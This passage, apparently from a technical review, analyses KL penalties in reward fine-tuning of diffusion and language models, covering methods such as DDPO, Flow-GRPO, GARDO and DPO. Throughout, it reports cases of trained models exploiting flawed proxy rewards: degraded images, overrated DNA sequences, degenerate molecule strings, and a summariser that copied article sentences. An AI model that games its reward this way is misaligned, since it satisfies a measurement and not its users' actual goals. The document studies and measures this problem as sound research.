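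Such a distribution seems unlikely to keep two thirds of the base model's diversity, as the trained model did. Training probably stopped long before the optimum, an inference that several of the published numbers support. Between 250 and 1,000 updates at λ = 12,500, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.78 and diversity fell from 44.6 to 37.2, and neither showed signs of levelling off. With λ unchanged and noisy sampling, a more aggressive optimiser setting raised ImageReward from 0.88 to 1.13 and cut diversity from 34.5 to 26.7. The optimiser's speed would have mattered much less if the penalty had determined the result.

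The penalty probably had some effect. After the same 1,000 updates, diversity was 43.1 at λ = 1,000 and 37.2 at λ = 12,500. Larger gradients cannot easily explain this gap, because the Adam optimiser rescales gradients to a standard size. At the start of training, when u = 0, changing λ changes the gradient's size but not its direction. The runs should therefore differ only once the u in the loss, which comes from the running cost, starts to offset the push from the reward.

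Domingo-Enrich and colleagues present λ as a more principled setting than the stopping time, which DRaFT depends on. Their results only partly support this, because a user who chose λ = 12,500 and trained for longer would probably get a model with much less varied outputs. Continuing the runs until reward and diversity levelled off would test the explanation directly.

### Learning from rewards without a gradient

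DDPO, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy sample, and the action is the next sample. The model's rule for choosing actions, its policy, is the Gaussian from which the sampler draws. The basic version minimises

L = −E[ r(X_1) Σ log p_θ(X_{t+h} | X_t) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and the sampled path counts as fixed. The reward enters only as a weight, so it can come from a physics simulation, an object detector or a human rater. Memory is also easier to manage, since each step has its own gradient. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, chose policy gradients for this reason, and because backpropagating through the whole path can be numerically unstable.

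For a sampler with control u, the gradient of one step's log-probability with respect to u is √h ε, where ε is the noise drawn at that step. Each update therefore moves the control towards noise that preceded a high reward and away from noise that preceded a negative one. On average, this policy gradient equals the gradient obtained by differentiating the reward, but individual samples are very noisy. For a base model dX = dB with 16,000 coordinates and a reward of twice the first coordinate, differentiation finds the right direction for a constant control from one sample. The policy gradient also contains random components in the other 15,999 coordinates, and needs about 16,000 samples before its typical error is no larger than the true gradient. Real networks share weights across pixels and steps, which makes the problem milder, but policy-gradient methods still need many samples.

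The basic version of DDPO can use each batch of samples for only one update. A second version makes several updates per batch by weighting each step by the ratio of its probability under the new parameters to its probability under the parameters that produced it. It clips this ratio to keep the updates small. Clipping limits the distance from the previous model, but many small updates can still take the model far from the base model. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives DDPO's objective as the expected reward alone.

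### Adding a KL term for each step

DPOK adds the missing penalty. Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise the output KL, which nobody can compute directly for a diffusion model, so they charged for its upper bound, the path KL, one denoising step at a time. With the reward weight set to 1, their loss for a sampled path is

L = −r(X_1) Σ log p_θ(X_{t+h} | X_t) + β Σ KL( p_θ(· | X_t) ‖ p_base(· | X_t) )

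The second sum is the running cost in discrete time.

The gradient of this loss omits one term from the full gradient of the penalised objective, which Fan and colleagues say they left out to make training efficient. The omitted term captures how changing an early step changes which states the sampler visits later, and therefore how large the later KL terms are. Without it, DPOK adjusts the early steps for their effect on the expected reward but not for their effect on the later KL terms.

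Omitting this term can change the result. In the curved example, the exact optimum gives outputs distributed as N(1.82, 0.09). Setting DPOK's average gradient to zero gives N(1.56, 0.15), with an initial control of 0.95 instead of 1.82. The early steps apply too little control because the gradient doesn't account for how they reduce the later control cost. With a linear reward, the later control is the same from every state, so the missing term is zero and DPOK reaches the exact optimum.

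### Flow-GRPO

A flow model's noiseless sampler rules out both parts of this loss, because it takes no random action to reinforce and has no finite KL divergence for a changed step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve both problems by training with one of the equivalent noisy samplers described earlier. With time running from noise to picture, their noise level is σ_t = A√((1 − t)/t), and the KL divergence of one step becomes

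KL of one step = (h/2) (1 + A²/2)² ‖v − v_base‖² / σ_t²

where v and v_base are the velocities of the fine-tuned and base models. The division by σ_t² makes late changes expensive. A given change in velocity adds nine times as much KL when 90% of the sampling time has passed as it does halfway through.

The algorithm samples a group of pictures for each prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The objective for each step is

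min( w·Adv, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Adv ) − β KL

where Adv is the advantage, w is the probability ratio from DDPO's second version and c is the clipping range. Comparing pictures within a group removes the need for a second network that predicts rewards. If the model makes only one update per batch, w is always 1. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes, the method then reduces to a policy gradient with a KL penalty, whatever the clipping range.

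Dividing by the standard deviation changes the meaning of β. The KL penalty per nat, in units of reward, becomes β times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The penalty per nat is therefore a tenth as large for a prompt whose images have a reward standard deviation of 0.02 as for one with 0.2, and it changes as training changes the spread. A single β no longer corresponds to one tilted distribution across all prompts. Like DPOK, Flow-GRPO also omits part of the KL gradient, because it differentiates the KL term only at the states it has already sampled.

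Liu and colleagues got their best results with a noise level of A = 0.7. At 0.1 the model explored too little and learned slowly, and well above 1 the pictures became so poor that the reward fell to zero and training failed. The memoryless schedule corresponds to A = √2, which gives about four times the variance of A = 0.7. The theorem that users can switch samplers after fine-tuning and still get the tilted distribution assumes the memoryless schedule, so it does not cover Flow-GRPO at its usual setting.

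Generating samples is the slowest part of training. Liu and colleagues made training more than four times as fast, without lowering the final reward, by using 10 sampling steps instead of the 40 used for normal image generation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards that have no useful gradient. One uses a detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, and another counts the wrong characters in a sign. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that tests these object properties, rose from 63% to 95%, and text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

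*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers have followed since mid-2025. *AdaGRPO* (2026) still uses the same clipped objective with a KL term for each step. Much of the other work concerns how to assign credit for the reward to individual steps. Flow-GRPO gives every step of a path the same advantage, although early steps determine the layout and late steps determine the details. TreeGRPO, one of the methods in the survey, splits a path into several branches and compares their rewards. The branches share every step before the split, so a difference in reward must come from the later steps. TreeGRPO also makes training 2.4 times as fast.

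Other variants reduce the amount of noise. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to clean up speech recordings, adds noise only in a window of early steps and optimises only those steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) removes the noisy sampler. Both variants reduce the compute needed for sampling, but a KL penalty computed only on the noisy steps does not measure how far the updated weights have moved the rest of the path.

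## Does the penalty prevent reward hacking in image and sequence generators, and at what price?

Training raises the proxy reward, so a high proxy reward does not show that the outputs have improved. The informative experiments vary the KL penalty and measure something training did not optimise. Most image studies measure other learned scores, but an early study of DNA sequences could measure the true objective.

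### A test with a known true score

In their 2024 paper, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model of eight-letter DNA sequences to generate ones that bind strongly to human transcription factors, the proteins that control gene activity. Only 4⁸ = 65,536 such sequences exist, and the researchers knew the true binding scores for this task, called TFBind. But they optimised the model using only the predictions of a neural network fitted to labelled examples.

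Their own method, ELEGANT, described earlier, learns a starting distribution as well as a control. They compared it with guidance, with training without a penalty, and with PPO with KL, a policy-gradient method that subtracts the penalty from the reward. They also tried two ways of limiting the unpenalised training. Truncation trains only the last fifth of the sampling path, and random truncation picks a new cut-off in every epoch. Both penalised methods used β = 0.01.

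| Method | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Random truncation | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Truncation | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with KL | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

ELEGANT scored 0.01 lower than the run without a penalty on the proxy, but 0.12 higher on the true reward. Truncation, which other researchers had suggested as a safeguard, hardly helped. The run without a penalty also left out the learned starting distribution, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. That run produced the same sequence every time, so its true score is for a single sequence that the proxy overrated, not a range of outputs.

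Training without a penalty probably still raised the true score above the base model's, and the penalised methods raised it more. The base model's average proxy score was 0.45, and its true score was probably similar, because the proxy is accurate on average for the base model's samples.

Guidance had the smallest gap between proxy and true score, but by far the largest path KL. In runs with β = 0.005, the reported path KL was 709 nats for guidance, 110 for PPO and 82 for ELEGANT. The paper's formula for path KL leaves out the factor of one half in the running cost, so the correct values may be about half as large. Most of this divergence probably comes from changes to the sampling path. If the base model were uniform over the 65,536 sequences, even a model that always produced the same sequence would have an output KL of only log 65,536 ≈ 11 nats. A high path KL is therefore a poor indicator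 of how much reward hacking has occurred.

The penalty did not preserve the base model's variety either. Pairs of sequences differed by an average of 5.3 edits for the base model, 2.5 for ELEGANT and 2.2 for PPO with KL.

A second task used fluorescent proteins, each 237 amino acids long, with β = 0.1. ELEGANT reached a proxy score of 0.98 with a reported path KL of 32 nats, compared with 0.94 and 624 nats for guidance and 0.96 and 95 nats for PPO with KL. ELEGANT had the highest score and the smallest divergence of the three, but the paper reports no true fluorescence for the generated proteins, so these results do not show whether the smaller divergence prevented reward hacking.

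### The effect on a large image model

*GARDO*, from December 2025, tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, the policy-gradient method described in the previous section, using the GenEval score as the reward. A picture can pass GenEval's object checks and still look bad, so the researchers also generated pictures for 200 prompts from a separate collection, DrawBench, and scored them with other models, including HPSv3, a newer version of the HPS preference score. They again measured diversity as the average distance between pictures made from the same prompt, this time in the feature space of the vision model DINOv3.

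These are the results after 2,000 training steps. "No division" means the method did not divide each picture's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards.

| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| β = 0 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| β = 0, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 28.5 | 15.91 |
| β = 0.01, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.73 |

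The fair comparison is between the two runs that did not divide by the group's standard deviation. There, the penalty raised HPSv3 from 6.91 to 10.17, slightly above the base model, and kept almost all of the base model's diversity, but it lowered GenEval from 0.94 to 0.81. Leaving out the division had little effect by itself, but it makes the same β penalize each nat of KL divergence at least twice as heavily relative to the reward, because GenEval rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation within a group is at most about 0.5.

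The penalised model had also improved less on the reward, which could explain part of its advantage in quality. Comparing models at equal reward avoids this problem. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Flow-GRPO on the same base model, with and without the KL penalty. The second task rewards accurate text in images.

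| Model | Score on its task | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

The penalised models had nearly the same task scores as the unpenalised ones and did better on all three other measures. Only their aesthetic scores stayed slightly below the base model's. The GenEval run with KL also reached 0.95, which suggests that a suitable penalty mainly lengthens training and need not lower the final reward.

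Another experiment in *GARDO* shows that the penalty slows training. It used DiffusionNFT, which trains on finished pictures with noise added and so does not need to store the sampling path. After 400 steps, GenEval was 0.94 without a penalty and 0.72 with β = 0.04. The penalised run needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90. Its HPSv3 was then 10.04, far above the 5.66 of the run without a penalty but down from 11.51 at 400 steps, so the extra training also reduced quality. Its diversity dropped to 13.70, not much better than the 11.78 without a penalty and well below the base model's 21.84.

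### What held-out scores can show

When several scores not used in training all fall, the pictures have probably become worse. A study that reports only one score can miss this reward hacking. In the Flow-GRPO run without a penalty, CLIPScore rose from 28.2 to 28.4 while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

High held-out scores are weaker evidence of quality. Preference models are trained on similar kinds of human ratings, so they can share blind spots, and an optimiser that exploits one model may also raise the scores from others. Hong and colleagues' test with pairs of clean and flawed pictures, described in the first section, showed how large such blind spots can be.

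Scores for single images also do not measure diversity. At 400 steps, the penalised DiffusionNFT model had a higher HPSv3 score than its base model but had lost more than a third of its diversity. DrawBench scores measure how training on GenEval affects other prompts, so they can miss damage limited to GenEval's own prompts.

The same base model has an average aesthetic score of 5.07 in *GARDO* and 5.39 in Zhu and colleagues' paper, although both used DrawBench prompts. This difference is larger than many of the effects the papers report, so absolute values are only safe to compare within one paper.

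### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

*GARDO* argues that a fixed penalty slows learning and limits exploration. Learning slows because the KL term grows as the tuned model moves away from the base model, until it dominates the training loss. Exploration suffers because the tilted distribution keeps the base model's odds between two pictures with equal rewards, so the rarer one remains less likely.

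The proposed remedy applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks unreliable. It measures a picture's uncertainty as the share of the batch that the picture outscores on the proxy reward, minus the average share it outscores on two other measures, an aesthetic score and ImageReward. A picture that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. This share rises or falls slowly if the average uncertainty moves outside its recent range.

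The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model after 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the KL loss exceeds 0.0001. These resets remove the limit on how far the model can move from the pretrained distribution in total. If the penalty applied to every picture and training reached the optimum before each reset, k rounds would produce a distribution proportional to p_base(x) exp(k·r(x)/β), the same as a single round with a penalty strength of β/k. Twenty rounds at β = 0.04 would be equivalent to one round at β = 0.002. Any lasting protection must therefore come from the choice of which pictures to penalise.

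A third component encourages variety by multiplying each picture's advantage, if positive, by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, again measured with DINOv3 features.

With β = 0.04 and 2,000 steps, the full method scored 0.95 on GenEval, 9.27 on HPSv3 and 24.95 on diversity. Without the variety component, it still scored 0.95 on GenEval, but only 8.61 on HPSv3 and 19.98 on diversity. The selective penalty and the resets therefore matched the speed of unpenalised training and avoided about two thirds of its losses in HPSv3 and diversity.

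The paper's claim that the full method generalises as well as the base model, or better, needs some qualification. The method uses two of the "unseen" scores, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, to select pictures for the penalty, and the diversity measure uses the same DINOv3 features as the variety component. HPSv3 had no role in training, and the full method scored worse on it than both the base model and the ordinary penalty at β = 0.01.

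*GARDO* also tested whether a penalty prevents a model from learning something its base model cannot do. The researchers trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten or eleven.

| Model | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
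| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The strong penalty clearly reduced the model's performance. The weaker one lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points on the object counts used in training but barely changed it for ten or eleven objects. At that strength, the penalty slowed learning without noticeably limiting generalisation. The full method did best with ten objects, though the variety component may have contributed as much as the selective penalty.

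### Choosing a better anchor

Zhu and colleagues keep the anchor fixed but use the base model's prediction with classifier-free guidance, and they penalise the squared distance from it. In this kind of guidance, which many image models use, the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Newer training methods often skip this step to save time. If the anchor also skips it, the penalty pulls the model towards the poor pictures that the base model makes without guidance.

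Their training method, Centered Reward Distillation, starts from an identity in the derivation of the tilted distribution. At the optimum, the reward equals β log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) + β log Z, where p_ref is the reference model's distribution. Nobody can easily compute Z, but it is the same for all pictures from one prompt. Subtracting the group's average from both sides removes it:

r(x_i) − average r = β [ log(p(x_i)/p_ref(x_i)) − average log-ratio ]

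The method trains the model to satisfy this equation. It estimates each log-ratio by adding noise to a finished image and comparing how accurately the current and reference models denoise it.

The reference model in this equation slowly follows the current model, so the method needs a separate penalty to keep the current model close to the fixed base model. The strength of that penalty is proportional to the picture's raw reward, so it lets low-scoring pictures change quickly but keeps high-scoring ones, which are more likely to exploit a flaw in the reward, closer to what the base model would produce.

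In an ablation that rewarded accurate text in images, a fast-moving reference model sped up learning, but the pictures degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds. Strengthening the fixed anchor slowed training but usually made the pictures look better, judging by samples.

Centered Reward Distillation reached 0.93 on GenEval, and its aesthetic score, ImageReward and PickScore were all above the base model's. On the text task, it reached 0.92 and matched the base model's ImageReward of 0.87. DiffusionNFT rendered text more accurately, at 0.97, but its ImageReward was −0.81. The two methods differ in more than their penalties, so the fixed anchor may not explain the whole gap. Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty had similar held-out scores to Centered Reward Distillation, whose main advantage is faster training. Zhu and colleagues did not measure diversity.

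### Experiments that do without the penalty

Some models show little reward hacking even without a KL term. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends Flow-GRPO to discrete flow models, which produce tokens instead of continuous values. Its base model, FUDOKI, represents a picture as 576 tokens. Training FUDOKI on PickScore without a KL penalty raised that score from 20.87 to 23.00 and improved five other scores on DrawBench. Several of those five also model human preference, so they would probably rise with PickScore whether or not they share its flaws. Training on GenEval without a penalty is a stricter test, because GenEval relies on object detection, which is very different from judging appearance. Five held-out scores improved there too, and only the aesthetic score fell slightly.

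This model reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps both with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 and without one, and the penalised version did better on most held-out scores. Computing the KL term increased training time by about 6%. Wan and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference in held-out scores may be due to chance.

The penalty in this experiment was also unusually weak. Its formula takes the geometric mean of the probability ratios of all 576 tokens, which makes the penalty much smaller than 0.01 per nat. As printed, the formula also compares the current model with a recent copy of itself, not with the base model. If the code does the same, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round of updates, but not how far it moves from the base model in total. This would help explain why the penalty had no visible effect on the speed of learning.

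In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for leaving the penalty out. They train Stable Diffusion v1.4 using policy gradients, with CLIPScore as the reward. They draw the training samples by sequential Monte Carlo, the parallel steering method from the first section, with four versions of each picture. They start by updating only 5 of the 20 denoising steps and add the rest in stages.

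They then added a KL penalty to this method. They report that it reduced reward hacking but gave worse results overall:

| Version of iADD | CLIPScore | Inception Score | Success on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without KL | 0.3830 | 1.3035 | 78% |
| With KL | 0.3800 | 1.3002 | 56% |

The Inception Score combines clarity and variety. The differences in the first two columns are too small to mean much, especially since the two versions used different procedures for choosing a checkpoint. The difference on hard prompts is large, but "success" there means a CLIPScore above 0.34, and CLIPScore is the training reward. Any penalty that limits how far training raises this reward should lower the success rate, even if the pictures become no worse. Neupane and colleagues also computed the Inception Score from CLIP features, so none of the three columns is independent of the reward. They acknowledge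 that CLIPScore has flaws. For the prompt "chicken playing chess", it may give a high score to a picture of cooked chicken next to a chessboard.

Leaving out the KL term also did not reduce the compute needed for training, because the parallel sampling uses so much. The method took 7.43 GPU hours to reach a CLIPScore of 0.388, compared with 2.55 for DDPO.

Neupane and colleagues also asked forty people to judge the pictures, which tests quality more directly than another learned score does. The raters saw pictures from iADD, DDPO, the base model and B²-DiffuRL, an extension of DDPO, without knowing which model made which. They chose iADD's pictures more often than DDPO's or B²-DiffuRL's. None of these models had a KL penalty, so the ratings show that changing the sampling and training schedule can improve on plain DDPO, but not whether a penalty would have improved the pictures further.

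## How does this relate to the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning?

Engineers who tune chatbots on human feedback usually maximise the objective from the first section, E[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_base), where x is now a whole answer to a prompt. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so this penalty is also a control cost that accumulates along a path. The parts correspond as follows:

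| Part | Diffusion model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random noise | the prompt |
| State | the noisy sample and the time | the prompt and the text so far |
| Random step | a Gaussian draw | the draw of the next token |
| Control | a shift in the Gaussian's mean | a change in the next-token probabilities |
| Running cost of one step | ½‖u‖²h | KL between the tuned and base next-token distributions |

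*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) sets up the problem with the choice of token as the action and the old text plus that token as the next state, so all the randomness lies in the choice of token. Tuning can give the next token any probabilities, so this is a case of Todorov's discrete control problem from 2006. For small changes, the KL divergence for one token is about half the mean squared change in log-probability, which matches the ½‖u‖² in the diffusion case.

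The value function also carries over to language models. V(text so far) is β log E_base[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over the base model's completions of the text. The optimal probability of a token is its base probability times exp((V_after − V_before)/β), where V_before and V_after are the values before and after appending the token.

Suppose the base model answers "No thanks" half the time, and "Yes please" and "Yes fine" a quarter of the time each. The reward is 1 for "Yes please" and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5. The optimal controller raises the probability of starting with "Yes" from 50% to 81%, although "Yes" alone has no reward. After "Yes", it raises the probability of "please" from 50% to 88%. After "No", it changes nothing because no reward is possible.

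### From token KL to answer KL

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio for the answer is a sum:

log( p(x) / p_base(x) ) = Σ_t log( p(x_t | x_<t) / p_base(x_t | x_<t) )

Here x_t is token number t and x_<t is the prompt and all the text before that token. Now average both sides over answers from the tuned model. The left-hand side becomes the KL divergence between answers. On the right, hold x_<t fixed and average term t over the next token. By definition, this gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, so

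KL(p ‖ p_base) = E_p[ Σ_t KL( p(· | x_<t) ‖ p_base(· | x_<t) ) ]

This is the chain rule for KL. In the example, the first token contributes 0.20 nats. The second contributes 0.33 nats, but only in the 81% of answers that start with "Yes", so the total is 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.33 = 0.47 nats.

Small changes to each token add up over a long answer. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a KL divergence of 10 nats. As the first section showed, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change a token's probability by at most ten percentage points. At 10 nats, however, a typical answer is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the tuned model as under the base model.

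Whether 10 nats is a lot also depends on the task. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that if a program marks answers right or wrong, the fully correct distribution closest to the base model is the base model restricted to right answers. Its KL divergence from the base model is the logarithm of one over the base model's success rate. For a question that the base model gets right 20% of the time, this is only 1.6 nats, so a tuned model at 10 nats has changed much more than correctness required.

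### Two simplifications compared with diffusion

For a language model, the path KL equals the output KL. A finished sequence of tokens contains its whole path, so only one path leads to it, and the fine-tuned and pretrained models have the same bridge. In a diffusion model, many noisy paths can lead to the same picture, so the path KL can exceed the output KL.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are a partial exception if users see only the final answer. The KL divergence of the full text can then exceed that of the answers alone. If the reward depends only on the answer, the two divergences are still equal at the optimum, because the optimal model keeps the base model's distribution of reasoning for each answer, by the bridge argument from the third section.

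The other simplification is that the initial value function bias disappears. Each prompt has its own constant Z, as each starting noise did, but users choose the prompts, so training isn't meant to change how often each one occurs. The optimum is a separate tilted distribution for each prompt, as intended.

### From melodies to chatbots

Jaques and colleagues took the penalty from Todorov and Kappen's control theory. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs and tuned it with rewards for following rules of music theory, using a frozen copy as the reference. Tuning cut the share of notes in excessively repetitive passages from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the tuned versions' melodies to the original network's. When the researchers tuned the network on the rules alone, it lost nearly everything it had learned from the songs. Its average note had a probability of about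 1 in 38 under the original network, which had 38 options to choose from.

In a second task, generating drug-like molecules as strings of letters, the model learned to exploit the reward by repeating the letter N or writing long chains of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues added penalties to the reward by hand to stop this. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30% to 36%, but the drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42 even though it was part of the reward.

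Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same penalty to GPT-2 with a reward model fitted to human choices. They used it to keep the outputs varied, to keep the model in the range where the reward model is valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the raters were not asked to judge. For continuations of 24 tokens, they held the KL divergence at 10 nats when rewarding positive sentiment and at 6 nats when rewarding vivid description. That is 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token, far more than in the 500-token example. Raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the base model's for 88% of the excerpts in the sentiment task and 86% in the description task.

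The KL penalty could not correct the raters' mistakes. In a summarisation task, the tuned model copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the raters were mainly checking for copying because this was quick to do.

They also compared trained models with the tilted distribution, using a known sentiment score as the reward. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the model's reward was still well below this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

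### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution as a posterior. The base model is the prior. The evidence is an imaginary event, "success", whose probability for an answer x is exp(r(x)/β). This requires rewards of zero or less, which subtracting a constant can ensure if the rewards have an upper limit. By Bayes' rule, the tilted distribution is then the probability of each answer given success, and its constant Z is the overall probability of success under the base model. For any distribution p, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on log Z:

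log Z ≥ E_p[r(x)]/β − KL(p ‖ p_base)

The right-hand side is the penalised objective divided by β. Statisticians call this kind of bound an evidence lower bound, and maximising it over p is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior. The gap between the two sides is KL(p ‖ p_tilt), by the identity in the first section.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. Maximising reward alone makes the model produce only its highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect. Methods that fit the tilted distribution by minimising forward KL, which is not a reinforcement-learning objective, also work well. Korbak and colleagues therefore attribute the success of penalised training to matching a distribution rather than maximising reward.

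The two descriptions have the same objective and the same optimum, so the results of penalised training alone cannot favour one over the other. The Bayesian view is more useful for separating two kinds of failure. The tennis example at β = 0.5 had a bad target, because the exact posterior consisted mostly of garish pictures. Ziegler and colleagues' two-million-sample runs had a well-defined target but approximated it poorly. Better optimisation would help only in the second case. The Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

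### Direct preference optimisation

The tilted distribution also leads to a training method that needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a rater preferred x_w to x_l. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of that choice is s(r(x_w) − r(x_l)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivation takes three lines:

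p_tilt(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

r(x) = β log( p_tilt(x)/p_base(x) ) + β log Z

P(x_w preferred) = s( β log( p_tilt(x_w)/p_base(x_w) ) − β log( p_tilt(x_l)/p_base(x_l) ) )

The constant Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the last line, much as it did in Centered Reward Distillation. DPO then replaces p_tilt with the network being trained and adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes this as a simple cross-entropy loss with no reinforcement learning.

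*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. In practice this implicit constraint is weaker than an explicit penalty, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. At β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the other give a predicted preference of 62%. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same prediction, although both answers are now less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability must go to other answers, perhaps ones that no rater compared. If comparisons covered every possible answer, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would rule this out, but real datasets cover very few.

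### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Fine-tuning with an explicit KL penalty requires measuring the KL divergence. Given the text so far, the exact divergence for the next token is a sum over the whole vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 500-token answer requires about 25 million terms. Most training code instead estimates the divergence from only the 500 tokens that the model sampled. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds up the log-probabilities of those tokens under the fine-tuned model and under the reference model, then subtracts one total from the other.

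Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls this log-ratio estimator k1 and proposes an alternative, k3. With ρ = p_base(x_t | x_<t)/p(x_t | x_<t), they are

k1 = −log ρ

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL divergence, because k3's extra term, ρ − 1, averages to zero over the tuned model's tokens. But k1 is negative whenever the base model gives the sampled token a higher probability than the tuned model does, while k3 is never negative because log ρ ≤ ρ − 1. The extra term cancels most of the noise in k1 when the two distributions are close. For two Gaussians with a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, Schulman found that the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At 0.5 nats the gap was much smaller, at 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

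If token log-ratios behaved like those Gaussians, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token, one 500-token answer would give a k1 estimate of 10 ± 4.5 nats and a k3 estimate of 10 ± 0.6. However, k3 can be very large for a token that is much less likely under the tuned model than under the base model. If the base probability is 0.5 and the tuned probability is 0.001, k3 is 493 on the rare occasions when the tuned model samples that token.

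*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a different remedy, called Rao–Blackwellisation. It samples the text but replaces each token's log-ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary. This removes the noise from the choice of each token but requires longer sums.

### Why the reward and the loss give different gradients

An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Let K be the estimated KL divergence of a sampled answer. When the weights change, the average of K changes in two ways:

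∇E_p[K] = E_p[∇K] + E_p[K ∇log p(x)]

The first term comes from how the estimate changes for a given answer, and the second from how the model changes which answers it produces. Code that adds K to the loss and differentiates it with the sampled answers fixed computes only the first term. Code that subtracts K from the reward treats K as a constant, so the policy gradient supplies only the second term.

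An example with one token and two options, A and B, shows the consequences. The base model gives each option a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives A a probability of 0.9. The table shows the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A. A positive value means training moves the model back towards the base model.

| Penalty | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.20 |
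| k1 in the reward | 0.20 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 |
| k3 in both | 0.20 |

k1 gives the correct gradient when it is placed in the reward. In the loss, it adds noise but no penalty on average, because its gradient is the gradient of log p. That gradient averages to zero since probabilities sum to one.

Placing k3 in the reward pushes the model further away in this example. The charge is 0.14 when the model draws A and 2.39 when it draws B, the option it already avoids. The policy gradient treats the larger charge as a reason to avoid B even more. (If the tuned model has instead made a rare token common, the same placement can pull it back.)

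Putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the token's forward KL, because weighting the tuned model's samples by ρ makes their average equal an average over the base model. GRPO, the method behind many reasoning models, uses this version. Its optimum is generally not the tilted distribution. Like DPOK, it also omits the effect of early tokens on the KL divergence of later ones.

### What happens in training

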